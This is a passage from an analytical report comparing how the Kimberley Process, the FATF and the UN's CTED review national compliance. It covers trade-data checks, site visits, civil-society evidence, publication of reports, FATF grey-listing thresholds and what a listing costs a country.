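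Suppose the importer recorded 120,000 carats instead. Someone might have brought in stones with forged certificates, or the exporting authority might have issued certificates that it left out of its statistics. If the weights matched but the importer recorded a value of $15 million, the exporter might have understated the price to pay less tax at home. A mismatch can also be innocent, because a parcel that leaves in December may arrive in January, and two valuers can honestly disagree about what a rough stone is worth. The working group can use a mismatch to decide where to ask questions, but can't answer them from the statistics alone.

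Export and import records can match even when diamonds have been smuggled. If smugglers take a diamond across a border before it has a certificate, and a trader then exports it as the second country's own, that country's export records will match the importing country's records. To find such diamonds, reviewers have to compare a country's exports with what it could have mined or legally imported.

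The Republic of Congo failed that test. It had been one of the first countries to volunteer for a review, but it could not account for the origin of large quantities of diamonds that it was officially exporting. Even if its export figures had matched the importers' records exactly, they would not have shown where the diamonds came from. The Kimberley Process removed the country in 2004, after a review mission. According to the scheme's own three-year review, the Kimberley Process had by 2006 used its formal dispute procedure only once, and that case ended in a removal.

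A sharp rise in exports can also mean that diamonds have moved from smuggling routes into legal trade. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports grew from $1 million in 1999 to $141 million in 2007, and the coalition lists this among the scheme's achievements for that reason. Reviewers need information about a country's mines to tell whether its exports rose this way or because it is selling its neighbours' diamonds.

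Zimbabwe's official export figures were suspiciously low after the diamond rush at Marange. Comparing them with importers' records would not have revealed the missing diamonds, because they had left without Zimbabwean certificates.

Reviewers can also look at prices. In 2013 Botswana produced 18% of the world's rough diamonds by weight and 26% by value, while Russia produced 29% by weight and 22% by value. Together with the world totals in the coalition's guide, these shares imply average prices of about $156 a carat for Botswana and $82 for Russia. If the average price of a country's exports suddenly moved towards its neighbour's, reviewers would have good reason to ask where the diamonds came from.

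Experts can sometimes tell where diamonds came from by examining the stones, because diamonds from one deposit tend to have a typical mix of sizes, shapes and colours. The World Diamond Council's specialists helped Ghana identify diamonds from elsewhere, and Belgium paid for research on such "footprints". This physical evidence doesn't depend on paperwork, but someone has to examine the parcel before a dealer mixes it with others.

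All these comparisons need accurate records. By 2006 the vast majority of participants were filing their statistics on time, but some participants and observers still doubted the accuracy of the data.

### Asking other governments

The FATF does something similar for international cooperation, where each request involves another country. Seven months before a visit, it invites its members and the regional bodies to describe their experience of working with the country under review, with good and bad examples. The assessors also choose particular countries to approach, and might ask a neighbour about cooperation between customs services.

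This can expose failures that the country's own totals don't show, because a government that made a request is well placed to confirm whether it received anything. In Monaco's evaluation, for example, the assessors pointed to five large cases whose results had never reached the countries that asked for them.

The assessed country sees all of the other governments' feedback and can respond to it. This is fair, since a foreign ministry may have misunderstood a delay or sent a poor request, but it may make some governments less frank because they will need the same country's help again. The method is also of little use for assessing domestic work, since a foreign prosecutor has no particular reason to know whether, for example, Belgian casinos check their customers properly.

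### What assessors can see on a visit

CTED's staff can check some things directly, as they did at Oslo's airport and port. At a border post, an expert can ask an officer what happens when a traveller's name matches a watch list, and see whether the equipment works. Reviewers could not learn either from reading a law that requires border checks.

It's much harder to check how a prosecutor chooses terrorism cases, or whether an intelligence service passes on what it knows. Much of the evidence is secret, and CTED depends largely on what officials are willing to tell it. CTED can ask the police and the financial supervisor the same question and compare their answers, but in Norway its team had only two days for all its meetings and inspections.

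The host government also knows when the team is coming and may staff a border post better than usual that day. Equipment and training are harder to improvise, so an inspection is better evidence of what a country can do than of what it usually does.

FATF teams have more time, with nine or ten days of meetings on a typical visit. The government drafts the programme, but the assessors can ask for more meetings, particularly if the early ones suggest a risk is higher than they thought. They can focus less on a lower-risk sector but can't drop it from the programme.

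The FATF expects agencies to send operational staff as well as senior officials to meetings with assessors. Assessors can't force anyone to be candid, but they can ask to meet an agency on its own. If nobody from the financial intelligence unit is present, a police investigator may be more willing to admit that the unit's reports are useless.

### What companies and campaigners may do

Civil society and industry have the strongest position in the Kimberley Process, because their experts can join the review team. These experts help question officials and write the report. Civil society and industry also sit on the working groups, and Benson writes that observers, like governments, must file annual reports. The working group's chair shares these with the other participants and observers. A campaigning organisation can therefore raise a problem long before the next visit, without waiting for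 a government to mention it.

In an FATF evaluation, companies and non-profit organisations provide evidence but are not members of the assessment team. Assessors should generally be able to meet them without an official present if there is concern that the official would inhibit the discussion. A private meeting may make a bank more willing to criticise its supervisor, but the bank still has its own reasons to exaggerate how carefully it checks customers.

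Companies' answers to reviewers can still count against them. In Belgium, the answers showed that most businesses outside finance underestimated their risks, which a regulator's statistics would probably not have revealed.

Non-profit organisations have a direct stake in the ratings. ICNL's *How Can Civil Society* explains that the FATF's Recommendation 8 covers charities and other non-profits, which terrorists could misuse to raise or move money. A government can harm legitimate charities by controlling them too strictly, so charities have evidence about the government's conduct that its submission may leave out. Belgium was rated only partially compliant with this Recommendation in 2025.

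Outside groups can also submit written evidence, often called a shadow report when it is written to be read alongside the government's own account. According to the Council of Europe's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, MONEYVAL compiles submissions from non-profits and other civil society organisations about the country's risks and their own experience of Recommendation 8. Its evaluation teams also meet civil society representatives.

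By November 2020 the FATF had published instructions on its website for non-profits that wanted to contribute. In its *Notes* (2020), the Global NPO Coalition on FATF welcomed this and suggested adding two links to the page: one to the Methodology, because submissions should follow its structure as far as possible, and one through which non-profits could propose organisations for the assessors to meet. It also suggested that the regional bodies have a similar page on their own websites.

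Assessors have to rate a country on particular criteria, so submissions that follow the Methodology are more useful to them. They can use a list of charities that lost their bank accounts, with the legal reason in each case, but can do little with a general complaint about repression. Suggestions about whom to meet would also make the team less dependent on the government's draft programme, which might include only groups on good terms with the authorities.

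CTED consults civil society separately from officials, as it did in Norway. Its teams consider the human rights and gender aspects of counter-terrorism on every visit, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee. CTED staff and the visiting specialists make the assessment. Campaigners can tell them how the police use a terrorism law, for example, but do not help write the findings, which they can do in the Kimberley Process.

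### Two missions to Zimbabwe

Outside evidence seems to have made a difference to the 2009 Kimberley review mission to Zimbabwe, which interviewed victims and witnesses. The team concluded that official bodies were running much of the smuggling at Marange. The government had no reason to tell them this, so they probably could not have reached that conclusion from its paperwork alone.

After the August 2010 mission, by contrast, the civil society coalition complained that the report did not document continuing abuses by the police and army. The coalition had been alleging such abuses for months, so the team almost certainly knew of the allegations.

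The reviewers may have found the evidence too weak or thought that violence by state forces lay outside their task. The scheme's requirements deal with smuggling and controls on diamonds, and its definition of conflict diamonds covers only rebel violence. Testimony about smuggling therefore bore directly on whether Zimbabwe complied, but testimony about beatings did so only if the reviewers read the rules broadly. Even excellent evidence from outside groups can have no effect if it doesn't fit the standard the reviewers are applying.

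### Interests, standing and reprisals

Industry reviewers have a conflict of interest, because diamond companies profit when a country gets a clean report. A reviewer from the industry might later buy the country's stones, and the firms that know most about its mines are often the ones that trade with it. The World Diamond Council also gives administrative support to the Kimberley chair and the chairs of the working groups, so it helps run the scheme as well as review its members.

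However, government officials often can't value a parcel of rough diamonds or recognise stones from another country. No organisation can send more than two people on a visit, and the whole team has to endorse the report. The industry also doesn't always put quick sales first. In 2011, for example, the World Diamond Council issued an instruction not to trade in Marange stones. A scandal that put off jewellery buyers could cost the trade more than one country's exports were worth.

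The industry also polices itself to some extent. At least one participant gives traders faster access to certificates if their associations accept detailed rules, official supervision and audits. Elsewhere, sellers give buyers warranties that their stones comply, and a trader who breaks the rules may lose membership of a trade association. The Kimberley Process considered this an effective threat in 2006, because membership is often vital to a business. But an association may not be eager to find violations by its own members, so reviewers should check its assurances.

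Some governments also object to campaigners because nobody elected them and they don't have to carry out the obligations. Many also depend on foreign donors. These would be good reasons not to let campaigners decide whether a country complies, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse their evidence, which reviewers can check like any other. Officials from a neighbouring country have interests too. In its 2006 review, the Kimberley Process called the inclusion of governments, industry and civil society a key ingredient of its success, but the civil society coalition still had to defend its equal standing in 2019.

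Outside organisations' access to reviews depends partly on money. More than 200 organisations took part in the original campaign against conflict diamonds, but they formed a coalition only in 2007. A fund then helped groups from poorer countries attend meetings and join reviews. Without such help, the outside organisations in a review would come mostly from rich countries, and they may know less about what happens at a particular mine.

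Money doesn't protect anyone from reprisals such as the arrest of Farai Maguwu in Zimbabwe. A private FATF meeting keeps officials from hearing what a witness says, but the government usually knows who was scheduled to attend. The FATF also expects assessors to be able to explain to the assessed country how they used outside sources on risk. This protects the country from findings based on rumours, but it may worry organisations which the government could close down.

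Pooling submissions, as MONEYVAL does, may make it harder to tell who supplied a fact, and groups abroad can pass on testimony without naming the witness. The government then can't question the witness, so reviewers have to look for confirmation elsewhere, and a small team on a short visit may not find any. Where people are too frightened to talk at all, reviewers may hear few complaints and could easily mistake that for a good record.

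## Are the reports published, and does it matter?

The FATF publishes every mutual evaluation in full, with all 51 ratings. CTED's reports circulate inside the UN system, and most findings of Kimberley review teams go only to the governments, companies and campaigning groups that take part in the scheme.

| | FATF | CTED | Kimberley Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the final report | Everyone | The state, the CTC and UN partners | Participants and observers, sometimes the public |
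| What the state can hold back | Nothing, without risking closer monitoring | Passages or the whole report, from UN partners | All or part of the report, from the public |
| The state's own submissions | Confidential | Public for 2001 to 2006 only | In principle public unless the state objects |

### The FATF: an open result from a closed process

Under the October 2024 procedures, a report usually goes online within six weeks of its adoption, unless the final quality check holds it up. The FATF secretariat writes a press release and a short summary in plain English. The assessed country may review these texts, but the secretariat remains responsible for them. Either the secretariat or the country may show the report to selected journalists up to a week early, under embargo.

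Nobody may share the confidential drafts and submissions behind a report with outsiders unless the country, the FATF and, where relevant, the document's author agree. When countries with good results report on their own progress during follow-up, the FATF publishes only its analysis of their legal changes, because its experts have not checked the rest. A country can put its own account on a government website and ask the FATF to link to it.

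A country that does not allow timely publication becomes subject to review by the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), the FATF body that monitors countries with serious deficiencies. The FATF reasons that withholding a report casts serious doubt on the country's compliance. The threat is weaker for small, poor countries because the ICRG gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with a money supply above $10 billion, with some allowance for the least developed. Other countries go into a pool, where they may wait without active monitoring, although the ICRG can take up their cases at any time.

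### CTED: reports for the UN

The Security Council has told CTED to share its country assessments with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and other UN agencies unless the assessed state asks it not to. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, CTED has shared 52 visit reports on a UN platform launched in March 2020, about one for every four visits it has made. States' refusals may not explain the whole gap, because many of the visits took place long before the platform existed.

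The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's outline of its review process includes no step for publishing a report and doesn't specify whether a government may release its own copy.

The CTC used to publish more. The reports that states sent it between 2001 and 2006 are still on its website, but it decided not to publish later ones. The global surveys, which gave the public at least regional figures, have also ended.

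### The Kimberley Process: a rule that few applied

The Kimberley Process began with secrecy as the default. Under its founding document, participants and observers should "make every effort to observe strict confidentiality" about review mission reports and discussions of compliance. The KP Civil Society Coalition recalls that some participants wanted to keep even trade statistics secret, on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Defenders of closed reports said some governments would not accept full scrutiny if their problems might become public.

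The statistics did become more public. By 2013 anyone could see charts and tables for the previous year, while participants could see fuller data going back to 2004.

The rule on reports also changed, apparently when the peer review system was revised in 2012. Participants agreed to publish annual reports and review visit reports on the public website unless the government concerned objected to publishing all or part of them. Little appeared in practice. National Jeweler's *The KP's trouble with transparency* (2013) criticized the website's section on review visits, which in June 2013 contained only a spreadsheet of dates and participants. The latest visit listed was two years old.

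That November, the plenary in Johannesburg decided that the scheme's administrative support office would ask participants to allow publication, according to the Kimberley Process communiqué (2013). This weakened the rule, because a government that would otherwise have had to object might now keep its report offline by not replying. In 2015 the coalition was still complaining that reports were not always published.

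New rules on peer review followed in 2019. Benson, writing for the diamond industry after the change, says that all members receive the reports but that precise recommendations almost never become public unless the plenary includes them in its final communiqué.

A communiqué can reveal very little. The Johannesburg plenary accepted the reports on Lebanon, Switzerland, the United States and Vietnam and asked for follow-up on their recommendations within six months, but the public text did not include the recommendations. It also mentioned five participants that were failing to meet the requirements on statistics, but did not name them.

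The Kimberley Process published no communiqué in 2023. Its participants, meeting in Zimbabwe, could not agree on a text, and the chair's statement went only to members, according to the World Diamond Council's *WDC President praises determination*. Agence Europe also reported that the expected communiqué never came out.

### What readers can do with a report

One of the FATF's stated aims is to alert governments and the private sector to areas that need strengthening. A foreign bank can take more care with customers from a country whose company register is unreliable, but only if it knows about the problem. People in the assessed country also read the published reports. The Belgian bar association, for instance, told the lawyers it represents about the assessors' criticism of their profession.

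CTED's narrower circulation suits the UN agencies that plan technical help. It doesn't help a parliament that wants to know whether its government's border controls work, or a charity that wants to compare the official account with its own experience.

The Kimberley arrangement is the hardest to reconcile with the scheme's purpose. *Paddles for Kimberley*, a critical agenda for reform, describes the scheme's most fundamental promise as its guarantee to consumers that diamonds are free of conflict and human rights abuse. A jeweller deciding how far to trust a certificate from a particular country would need to read the latest review of that country's controls.

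Publication also lets outsiders check whether reviewers treat countries alike. When Estonia argued for a higher rating, it could compare its statistics with those in other countries' evaluations. This check is only partial, because published FATF reports leave out the draft ratings. People outside the UN can't compare CTED's reports this way, so they must largely trust CTED's claim that it applies the same method everywhere.

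Confidential findings can leak. In June 2013 a press report claimed that the United States was failing to meet the Kimberley minimum requirements. The State Department disputed the story and complained that it came from a leaked copy of the review report, which the story's author denied having. Readers could not tell who was right. National Jeweler argued that the scheme should put completed reports online, with sensitive passages removed, so that all journalists could work from the same text.

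*Paddles for Kimberley* makes the stronger claim that some crises persist only because nobody has brought them to public attention. Events in South America partly support this. In 2006 a civil society report identified diamond fraud in Brazil. The government stopped exports for six months, opened a criminal investigation and reformed its controls. Another civil society report that year documented serious breaches in Venezuela, which came under pressure and stopped its official trade in 2008. But mining there continued, and smugglers probably took most of the diamonds to neighbouring countries.

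Publicity seems to have forced a response in both countries but solved the problem in only one. Both times, campaigners had published their own investigations. An official review in cautious language might attract less attention, but a government would find it harder to dismiss as the work of activists.

### What secrecy protects

Benson defends working behind closed doors on the grounds that it allows vigorous debate and that the aim is to get results, "not simply to name and shame". He says that most difficult cases improved after reviewers recommended a programme designed for the country, often with its tacit support. But he also says that governments went along with these programmes because they could not afford to lose access to the legal diamond market. That threat would still exist if the reports were public, so his account doesn't show that secrecy produced the results.

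Secrecy may matter more for getting reviewers into a country. A government that expects an embarrassing public report can refuse a CTED visit with far milder consequences than if it refused an FATF evaluation. The Kimberley scheme lies in between, since a government decides when to invite a team but depends on the scheme for its diamond trade. At the Johannesburg plenary, after the presumption had shifted towards publication, eight governments had outstanding invitations for visits, including China, Guinea and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The new rule evidently did not deter them, but this is weak evidence because they could still have objected to publication.

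Officials may also speak more freely if their words stay private, so the FATF keeps interviews and submissions confidential while publishing its conclusions. This protects officials from being quoted, but they still have a reason to hold back, because admitting a failure may lower their country's public rating.

CTED has the best reason for secrecy, because a list of unguarded border crossings could help terrorists. But this only justifies removing the sensitive passages. CTED already removes passages from the reports it shares with UN partners when a state asks, and could prepare a public version in the same way. The FATF publishes ratings of how well countries investigate terrorist financing, so the subject as a whole can't be too sensitive to publish. Redaction would, however, give governments a reason to call embarrassing passages security risks, and somebody would have to check those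 claims.

Public criticism can also backfire. The political scientist Jack Snyder argues that shaming often produces anger, resistance or denial, especially when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local practices. He is writing about human rights campaigns, though. Criticism of a company register is less likely to feel like contempt for a nation. Peer review also lowers this risk, because the government's own allies have usually approved the report. The risk is greater when the reviewers come mainly from rich countries and the country under review is poor.

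### Does publication make governments fight over wording?

Publication probably matters, although the FATF's ratings are a poor test of this. A bad rating can lead to closer monitoring, so a government would contest it even if nobody outside could read it. The wording of the findings is a better test. When MONEYVAL raised Estonia's rating for financial intelligence, delegations also softened the findings to match, and a mismatch between rating and findings matters more when outsiders can compare them.

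The Kimberley Process offers a rough comparison between public and private texts. Its members can circulate a critical review report among themselves, but in 2023 they could not agree on a public communiqué. Because a communiqué records the year's decisions, they may have been arguing about substance as well as about what to make public.

The rule for settling disagreements affects how much damage such a fight can do. An FATF draft stands by default, so a dispute over its wording normally ends with a published report. The Kimberley Process publishes no communiqué without agreement, so holding out is an effective way to suppress unwelcome language.

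More openness doesn't necessarily make governments stricter with one another, either. MONEYVAL publishes the minutes of its meetings, and delegations still overruled the assessors on Estonia.

### Research on peer and public pressure

In *Fears of the Peers*, Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and colleagues studied why reviews by other states carry authority. In a later article, Carraro, Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen surveyed and interviewed participants in five peer reviews to compare how much pressure each review exerted through other governments and how much through the public. The amounts differed between reviews, and neither the policy area nor the host organisation explained why.

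This suggests that a review's subject doesn't determine how much public pressure it can create. Even a few cases can count against a simple explanation. For example, if two reviews in the same organisation exert different pressure, the organisation alone can't explain the difference. But five cases aren't enough to isolate the effect of publishing reports, because the reviews also differ in membership, procedures and consequences.

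FASoS Research's notice announcing the article, *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*, describes the puzzle of why some states adopt policies under peer pressure and others don't. A survey of participants can't settle that, because it records only how much pressure they perceived. To find out whether publication changes conduct, researchers would also need to track what governments did after the reviews.

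### Two changes of practice

Two of the three regimes changed their publication rules, which might allow a better test of whether publication matters. The CTC stopped publishing states' reports after 2006. Only someone with access to the later, confidential reports could compare them with the earlier ones to see whether governments became more candid when publication stopped. The comparison would have to allow for CTED's visits, which began at about the same time and gave governments another reason to be accurate. Many states missed their deadlines even when reports were published, so publicity was not enough to make them punctual.

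The Kimberley Process moved in the opposite direction, towards publication, in 2012, but so unevenly that there is no clear date from which reports became public. It also tightened its standards at about the same time. The 2013 plenary turned several recommendations into minimum requirements, and the scheme introduced a questionnaire about anomalies in countries' statistics. If controls improved afterwards, any of these changes might be the reason.

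A fairer test of whether publication matters would select the reports to publish by date or lottery, instead of letting governments choose. Governments with good reports have less to lose by publishing them, so comparing participants that published with those that refused would not answer the question.

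## What happens to a country with a bad review?

A poor FATF report starts a series of steps that can end with the country on a public list, which foreign banks treat as a warning. The first steps follow directly from the ratings. The Kimberley Process has one serious penalty, exclusion from the certified diamond trade, and rarely uses it. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee and its staff cannot impose penalties, but they can ask a government to account for its progress and put it in touch with organisations that offer help.

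### Three levels of monitoring

When the FATF plenary adopts a report, it places the country in regular follow-up, places it in enhanced follow-up or refers it to the ICRG. Regular follow-up is the default. The FATF's October 2024 procedures set numerical thresholds for the two stricter levels, and meeting any one of them is enough. The FATF amended the procedures in June 2026, so some of the thresholds may have changed.

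| What the FATF counts | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the ICRG |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technical ratings | One non-compliant, or five partially compliant | 15 non-compliant or partially compliant |
| Weak ratings on the six core Recommendations | One partially compliant | Three non-compliant or partially compliant |
| Moderate outcomes | Six | Nine low or moderate, at least two of them low |
| Low outcomes | One | Six |

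The six core Recommendations contain the most basic duties. A country must criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing (Recommendations 3 and 5) and freeze terrorists' assets (6). Its banks must check who their customers are (10), keep records (11) and report suspicious transactions (20).

A country in regular follow-up has three years to address its key recommended actions, after which it reports on its own progress. Experts check only the legal changes. Other governments receive the rest of the report for information and discuss it only if the country admits that it is behind. If it does, the plenary may demand a second report for experts to examine, which gives a government some reason to describe half-finished work as largely complete.

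In enhanced follow-up, experts rate each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If any action is rated below "largely addressed", the FATF arranges a mission to the country within six months to meet ministers and judge their commitment. If the mission achieves too little, the FATF issues a formal statement that the member is insufficiently compliant, and the plenary can raise the question of suspending its membership.

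Malaysia belongs in regular follow-up under these thresholds. It had no weak technical ratings and five moderate outcomes, one fewer than triggers enhanced follow-up. Belgium meets more than one of the criteria for enhanced follow-up, with one non-compliant rating, six partially compliant ones and nine moderate outcomes. If two of those nine outcomes had been rated low, it would have met the test for referral to the ICRG.

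### How much one rating can matter

Suppose a country is rated partially compliant on six Recommendations, only one of them core, and non-compliant on none. It is rated substantial on three outcomes, moderate on six and low on two.

This country meets a test for enhanced follow-up in every row of the table, but none of the tests for referral. It has six weak technical ratings, and the threshold for referral is 15. One of the six is on a core Recommendation, where the threshold is three. Eight of its outcomes are rated low or moderate, against a threshold of nine, and two of those eight are rated low, against a threshold of six.

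Suppose the plenary had rated one of the three substantial outcomes as moderate. The country would then have nine low or moderate outcomes, two of them low, and the plenary would refer it to the ICRG. If the plenary also raised one of the low ratings to moderate, the country would still have nine low or moderate outcomes, but only one would be low, so it would be in enhanced follow-up instead.

Governments therefore have good reason to contest even a single rating, though winning doesn't always keep them off the grey list. In 2022 Monaco won the upgrade it sought for international cooperation, but it still ended up on the list.

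With fixed thresholds, two countries with almost identical systems can face very different consequences because of one debatable judgement. But the thresholds also mean that nobody has to propose action against a particular country, as somebody must in the Kimberley Process.

### The observation year and the size test

A country that the plenary refers to the ICRG has an observation period, usually a year, before it can go onto the grey list. It has this time to carry out its recommended actions, with help from the body that evaluated it. For an FATF member, the period starts when the plenary adopts the report, and for other countries it starts when the FATF plenary adopts the list of actions.

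The ICRG applies its size test at the start of this period and again at the end. FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with a money supply above $10 billion come under active review, because their failings could do the most damage to the international financial system. The body that evaluated a country in the pool follows its progress, and the ICRG checks each year whether the country has passed the threshold.

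The UN's least developed countries get further concessions. Even one above the $10 billion threshold can go into the pool if the ICRG agrees that it poses no significant risk. If the ICRG reviews it, the observation period is normally two years. Without these concessions, the ICRG would probably be reviewing a large share of the world's poorest states. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in these countries were low, according to the Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Six low outcomes out of 11, or about 55%, are enough for referral.

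Governments can also nominate a country without waiting for its evaluation, for example because it consistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators. The nominating governments must have direct and specific knowledge of the problem, and the plenary must accept the nomination. The country then gets no observation period.

### Onto the grey list, and beyond it

At the end of the observation period, one of the ICRG's regional Joint Groups examines what the country has done. If the country has completed or largely completed its actions, it can leave the process without appearing on the grey list. Otherwise the group draws up a revised plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the list.

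A draft rating stands by default, but the plenary has to agree by consensus to list a country. That gives the country's allies another chance to protect it.

A country on the grey list reports on its progress at least every second plenary. If it misses most of its deadlines or stops cooperating, the FATF can move it to the blacklist, formally the list of jurisdictions "subject to a call for action". The FATF then calls on governments to have their banks make extra checks on business with that country. If the country still doesn't act, the FATF can call for countermeasures.

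The process can take years, as it has with Myanmar. According to a notice by Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), Myanmar committed to a plan in February 2020, and the plan expired in September 2021. The FATF called for extra checks in October 2022, when most of the plan had still not been carried out. Four years later, it had not called for countermeasures. It warned in October 2026 that it would consider them if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

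The FATF calls for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, lists those for North Korea. The FATF asks governments to make their banks end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, which are accounts that banks use to make payments for each other across borders. It also asks governments to close North Korean banks' branches and limit other business. Neither country has met the FATF's demands, although Iran, which has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, made limited progress on freezing assets in 2026. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions for other reasons, so the FATF had less left to threaten them with.

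### Leaving the list

A country leaves the grey list in two steps. The ICRG first decides from documents that the country has completed its plan, and then sends a team to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The team has at least five members, who must know the case from the earlier reviews. They normally stay two days, during which they question officials and private firms, meet a minister or equivalent, and visit the financial intelligence unit if it is relevant to the plan.

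Algeria made its commitment in October 2024. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) records that the FATF judged Algeria's plan substantially complete in February 2026. The FATF removed Algeria from the list that June, after the visit. Côte d'Ivoire also joined the list in October 2024 and left in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left with it.

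The visit lasts two days, much less time than the original assessors had, and covers only the items in the plan. The FATF does not rate effectiveness again when it removes a country from the list, so the old outcome ratings remain until the next mutual evaluation. Removal therefore shows that a government completed an agreed set of reforms, some of which may only just have started to work.

### What a listing costs

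The FATF does not require banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it tells governments that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. Some national rules are stricter. The UK government's *Money laundering advisory notice* defined a "high-risk third country" as one on either FATF list, which put grey-listed countries in the same legal category as Iran. Elsewhere, how much a listing harms a country depends mostly on how banks and investors react.

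*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, examines quarterly capital flows from 2000 to 2017 in 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies. The FATF had listed 42 of them at some point. Investors also react to many other things, such as American interest rates and a country's growth and credit rating. To separate these influences from the effect of the listing, the paper uses lasso, a statistical technique that picks the relevant factors from a long list of candidates.

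The IMF working paper "The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" estimates that capital inflows fell on average by 7.6% of GDP when the FATF put a country on its grey list. Direct investment fell by 3.0%, investment in shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. The parts add up to more than the total, presumably because the researchers estimated each one separately.

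The 7.6% figure is a share of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual output of $100 billion produces about $25 billion a quarter, so it would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter. The loss doesn't seem to last at that level. In a simpler analysis of the quarters around each listing, Kida and Paetzold found a sharp fall followed by a recovery. They also found signs that some of the money moved into informal channels, though too little to explain most of the fall.

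A newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same $100 billion economy. In a separate test comparing flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, the drop was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Lagarda and Verastegui wanted to separate the effect of the formal listing from changes banks had already made in anticipation. A listing follows a published evaluation and usually an observation period, so some banks will have adjusted long before it. The lower estimate therefore leaves out part of the effect of a bad review.

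In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) counted monthly payments between countries from 2004 to 2014, using records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. They found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. The counts also don't show how much money was involved. If banks mostly turned away small transfers, the value of payments would have fallen much less than their number.

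The FATF's effect is hard to isolate in all these studies because the FATF chooses countries where something is already wrong. Investors may be leaving because of corruption or a political crisis that also weakened the country's financial controls. Statistical controls reduce this problem, but researchers can't measure everything an investor worries about. Earlier results were mixed. According to Kida and Paetzold, Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, while Morse found that bank lending and deposits from abroad fell by about 15%.

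A listing probably reduces the money coming into a country, but the best recent estimates of the reduction differ by a factor of three or more. Banks, businesses and their customers bear most of that cost directly, although the government has to act. Collin and colleagues point out that listed countries tend to be poorer than average, so the burden falls mainly on developing countries.

Some of the damage remains even after a country has done what the FATF asked and left the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that delisting reversed only 40 to 70% of the effect, probably because banks that have ended a relationship find it costly to rebuild. If so, a government has the most to gain from acting during the observation period, before it is listed.

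### Exclusion from the diamond trade

Kimberley Process participants can agree to suspend or remove a country without following a fixed series of steps like the FATF's. Nobody else in the scheme may then buy that country's rough diamonds. How well this works depends on where the country's diamonds come from.

The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 on suspicion that its certificates were being used to pass off diamonds smuggled from neighbouring countries as legitimate. After the removal, those certificates no longer gave access to the legal market, so the penalty dealt directly with the problem.

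The Central African Republic was a harder case because it mined its own diamonds. Participants suspended it on 23 May 2013, two months after rebels overthrew the government. The case fitted the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which made suspension easier to justify than it had been for Zimbabwe. But mining continued, and the country's diamonds turned up in international shipments, according to the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014).

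The participants tried to intercept the diamonds in other countries. They asked importing countries to photograph suspicious parcels so that experts could compare the photographs with how Central African diamonds typically look. They also asked trading countries to seize any Central African diamonds they found, and encouraged technical help for the Central African Republic and its neighbours. The country could still export small samples for this research. The suspension required more monitoring from other participants because they could no longer use the country's certificates to track its trade.

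In June 2015 the participants relaxed the ban. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) allowed exports from "compliant zones" once the government had put agreed controls into effect and a review mission had completed its report. Participants also had to supply detailed export data and photographs. The arrangement had a similar weakness to the approval of particular companies at Marange, since a trader could bring a stone into the zone from a mine outside it and export it with a valid certificate.

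The compliant zones gave the Central African government something to gain from improving part of its territory before it controlled the rest. The participants had to negotiate this intermediate step as a special case, whereas the FATF has a standard set of such steps. When the only standard penalty is to cut off a country's legal diamond trade, governments will hesitate to use it for anything less than a war or obvious fraud.

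### What CTED can ask for

A state that CTED has visited must explain what it has done about the recommendations within nine months of receiving the final report. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) may then ask it for an oral briefing, to be held within 15 months, according to the committee's outline of the process. The outline sets out no further step for a state that reports little progress. CTED's reports also contain no ratings, so no threshold can trigger closer monitoring.

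The process offers more help. CTED can apparently refer a state's needs to organisations that design training and other support from the preliminary findings, so help might start before the CTC adopts the full report. For a state that wants to improve its border controls but lacks trained staff, this is more useful than a warning to foreign banks.

A state that doesn't want to act faces little pressure. It also writes its nine-month report itself. A return visit is a better test, but the government has to agree to it.

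The FATF does enforce two of the duties in resolution 1373, though, because criminalising terrorist financing and freezing terrorists' assets are also core FATF Recommendations. A country that fails on both qualifies for referral to the ICRG if it gets one more weak rating on a core Recommendation. The FATF doesn't enforce the resolution's rules on border control and safe haven, so a government could neglect them without risking its place in the financial system.

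## Are powerful states reviewed as strictly as weak ones?

Assessors have criticised powerful states. The FATF has twice given the United States its lowest rating for preventing the misuse of companies. But it has never put the United States or any other G7 country on its grey list, and its members rejected a change that would have exposed several large economies to listing. In the Kimberley Process, a group of governments kept Russia's war in Ukraine off the agenda.

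### The ratings of the United States

The FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, exactly ten years after the previous one. It carried out the review with its regional bodies for the Caribbean and the Asia-Pacific, so small states took part in the assessment.

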